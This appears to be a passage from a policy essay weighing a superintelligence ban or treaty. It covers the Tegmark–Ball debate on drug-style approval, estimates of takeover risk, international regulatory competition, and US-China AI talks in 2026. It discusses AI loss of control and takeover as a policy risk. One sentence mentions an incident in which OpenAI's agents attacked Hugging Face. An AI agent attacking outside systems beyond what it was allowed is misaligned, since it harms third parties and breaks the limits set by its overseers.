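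Someone could accept that the danger is real and still doubt that a treaty is the best response. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It finds the argument much less developed where the book claims that a treaty is the best way to avoid catastrophe and that governments must enact it now. Scher and colleagues do argue for urgency, pointing out that each year of delay spreads more chips around the world and gives governments more time to build secret facilities. This is a good reason to think an early treaty would work better than a late one, but it does not show that either would work well enough.

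### Whether drug-style standards would amount to a ban

Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defended the Statement against Dean Ball in a debate that Shapira hosted in late 2025. Tegmark said that a law need not mention superintelligence. The government would list outcomes to prevent, such as a model helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and each developer would have to show that its system would not cause them. The regulator would turn away any developer that could not show this until it could. Tegmark believes that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence, so nobody could meet the standard. An FDA for AI would therefore keep superintelligence off the market for as long as the Statement would, without a separate ban.

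The Statement would be equivalent to drug-style approval only if developers needed permission before training. The Statement covers development, while most of Tegmark's examples concerned what a company must show before it launches a product. A rule about launches would let a developer build superintelligence and use it inside the company. Tegmark also wants to forbid building it, but he bases that argument more on the rules for dangerous pathogens than on those for medicines. He noted that a biologist needs approval and a special laboratory before trying to make bird flu spread through the air, while no binding American law stops a company from trying to automate AI research.

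Ball thought that developers would hold back any model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide would not have sold it either if they had known what it did. He greatly exaggerated the number of American victims, putting it at more than 100,000, but he was right that a company can do terrible harm through ignorance.

Ball doubts that lawmakers could define superintelligence in a statute. He imagines a future model, called GPT-7, that has solved the great open problems of mathematics, writes code and reasons about law better than any person, and speeds up AI research. He expects something like it by about 2030. He thinks it could be harmless, but it might well count as superintelligent, and he fears that a ban would cover it. Tegmark answered that the Statement is vague on purpose. He hopes people will agree on a ban before experts settle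 the definition, just as they agreed that the law should forbid child pornography before experts settled the exact age at which childhood ends.

Tegmark is right that a regulator doesn't need to define "superintelligence". The FDA doesn't need to define "dangerous drug", because every new drug has to go through the same process. But a law on AI would still have to specify which systems need approval. Tegmark would include any system that plausible experts think could cause harm, and a hypothetical GPT-7 that speeds up AI research would surely qualify. Ball assumes that this system would be harmless, which its developer would have to prove, while Tegmark assumes that nobody could prove it. Neither man has had such a system to examine so far.

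They also disagree about how much harm a ban would do. Ball argued that strict regulators preserve the assumptions of the period that created them. He said the FDA relies on average results from large groups, although one patient's cancer differs from another's, and the businesses that run the trials have an interest in keeping them. He also expects an AI regulator to block useful models under pressure from people whose jobs are at risk. A narrower rule would worry him less. He would oppose a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he would not fear the results. Tegmark agreed that the pressure over jobs was a real danger, and said he would be happy to begin with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that a model will not overthrow the American government. This requirement might not be light for a very capable model,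 since no developer can reliably calculate that risk.

Tegmark thinks the world could have most of AI's benefits from tools that people control, such as driverless cars and programs that help to discover drugs. He would rather have safe superintelligence in twenty years than rush to build it in three. How much he is asking people to give up depends on whether such tools would be nearly as useful as superintelligence. If only superintelligence could prevent half of all deaths, a twenty-year delay would mean about 600 million preventable deaths. It would save lives on balance only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 7.5 percentage points. Tegmark estimates that people would lose control more than nine times in ten, which would easily justify the delay. Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01 per cent, which would make the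 same delay a disaster. Neither man accepts the method behind the other's estimate.

Ball's greatest fear is tyranny. He said that under a ban, only an officially approved group could study superintelligence, and that this group might become a monopoly or a global cartel of governments. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could help authoritarian rulers, because it would concentrate chips in monitored places and keep track of researchers. They think the present course is worse, because it could let between one and ten people control a private company's superintelligence. For most of its duration, their treaty would give its enforcers wide powers of inspection but no superintelligence. Ball's objection applies better to the treaty's final stage, when a single monitored project might build one. Scher and colleagues leave open who would control it.

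Ball also argued that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. If he is right, a ban would prevent people from collecting the evidence that could end it. Supporters of a ban have to hope that theory and experiments on weaker models will be enough, which nobody has shown. But the premise is also a problem for Ball, because if Cohen and colleagues are right about tests, building the system gradually and watching what happens isn't a safe way to learn.

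### Why drug standards rose, and why AI standards might not

Strict rules for medicines spread from the United States to other rich countries, rather than setting off the race to the bottom that opponents of national limits on AI often predict, in which developers move to the laxest country and the others relax their rules to keep up. The United States began to demand proof of efficacy in 1962. The European Economic Community told its members in 1965 to require authorisation before sale, Britain passed its Medicines Act in 1968, and West Germany required proof of efficacy in a law of 1976. In 1990 American, European and Japanese regulators began working with the drug industry to agree on common standards for trials. Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* describes how regulators abroad took up the FDA's ideas, including its sequence of trial phases.

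Drug companies had a reason to prefer lax countries, and in the 1960s they brought many new drugs to Britain before the United States. But they also wanted to sell in America, the largest market, so they had to run the trials that the FDA required, and they could use the results elsewhere. Thalidomide had also frightened voters in many countries. Above all, a government that tightened its rules protected its own people even if its neighbour stayed lax, because most of the injuries then happened in the neighbouring country.

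A country that takes an existential risk keeps much of the gain but shares the danger with everyone else. About one person in 24 is American, so a government that counted only American lives would accept about 24 times as much risk for the same benefit as one that counted everyone's. A smaller country would accept even more. Leading in AI could also bring military power, which approving a heart drug early does not. The prospect of selling in a large market does little to restrain a developer or an army that uses a model itself and sells nothing abroad.

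Ball thinks the United States would lose a great deal by slowing down when others don't. Tegmark replied that there are two races. One is for economic and military strength, and he thinks a country can win it with AI tools it controls. The other is to release a superintelligence that nobody can control before anyone else does. He calls this a "suicide race" because the winner would lose power along with everybody else. He is confident that the Chinese Communist Party would never allow a Chinese company to build something that could overthrow the party.

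Tegmark's reasoning is sound for any government that believes in the danger, because a country can send pollution down a shared river but can't confine extinction to its neighbors. It is less clear what governments believe. As evidence about China, Tegmark repeated Elon Musk's story of telling senior officials there in 2023 that a superintelligence would run the country in place of the Party. Tegmark said that China issued its first AI regulations within a month, but it had published draft rules on generative AI in April, several weeks before Musk's visit. The rules show that the Party wants to control chatbot output, but they are weak evidence that it fears losing control to AI.

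### Talks between Washington and Beijing

China's president, Xi Jinping, told Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and make sure that it always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

The meeting was their third of the year. At the first, in Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Officials held the first of these talks in September as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump,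 Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the aims of that dialogue before he left for Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the two sides meant to share good methods for testing advanced models, avoid misunderstandings, keep human judgement in control, and warn each other directly about serious incidents. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments build up to their treaty through steps like these, because no government is ready to sign all of it. A warning system would be useful even without a treaty, but only if governments learned of incidents faster than OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

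The clearest result from Shenzhen concerned weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Even if both sides comply, the understanding limits only what armed forces do with AI, not which models anyone may train.

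China's account of the meeting also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. According to VOA, Trump said at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Some members of Congress want the opposite, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who wrote that month that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

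Their governments are fighting over the chips that a treaty would have to track. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries, and China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the dispute as unresolved. Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because that lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy because it is trying to build its own supply, though he thinks it is many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors could no longer track most of the world's AI chips from a few factories in countries friendly to the United States, and would also need access to Chinese factories.
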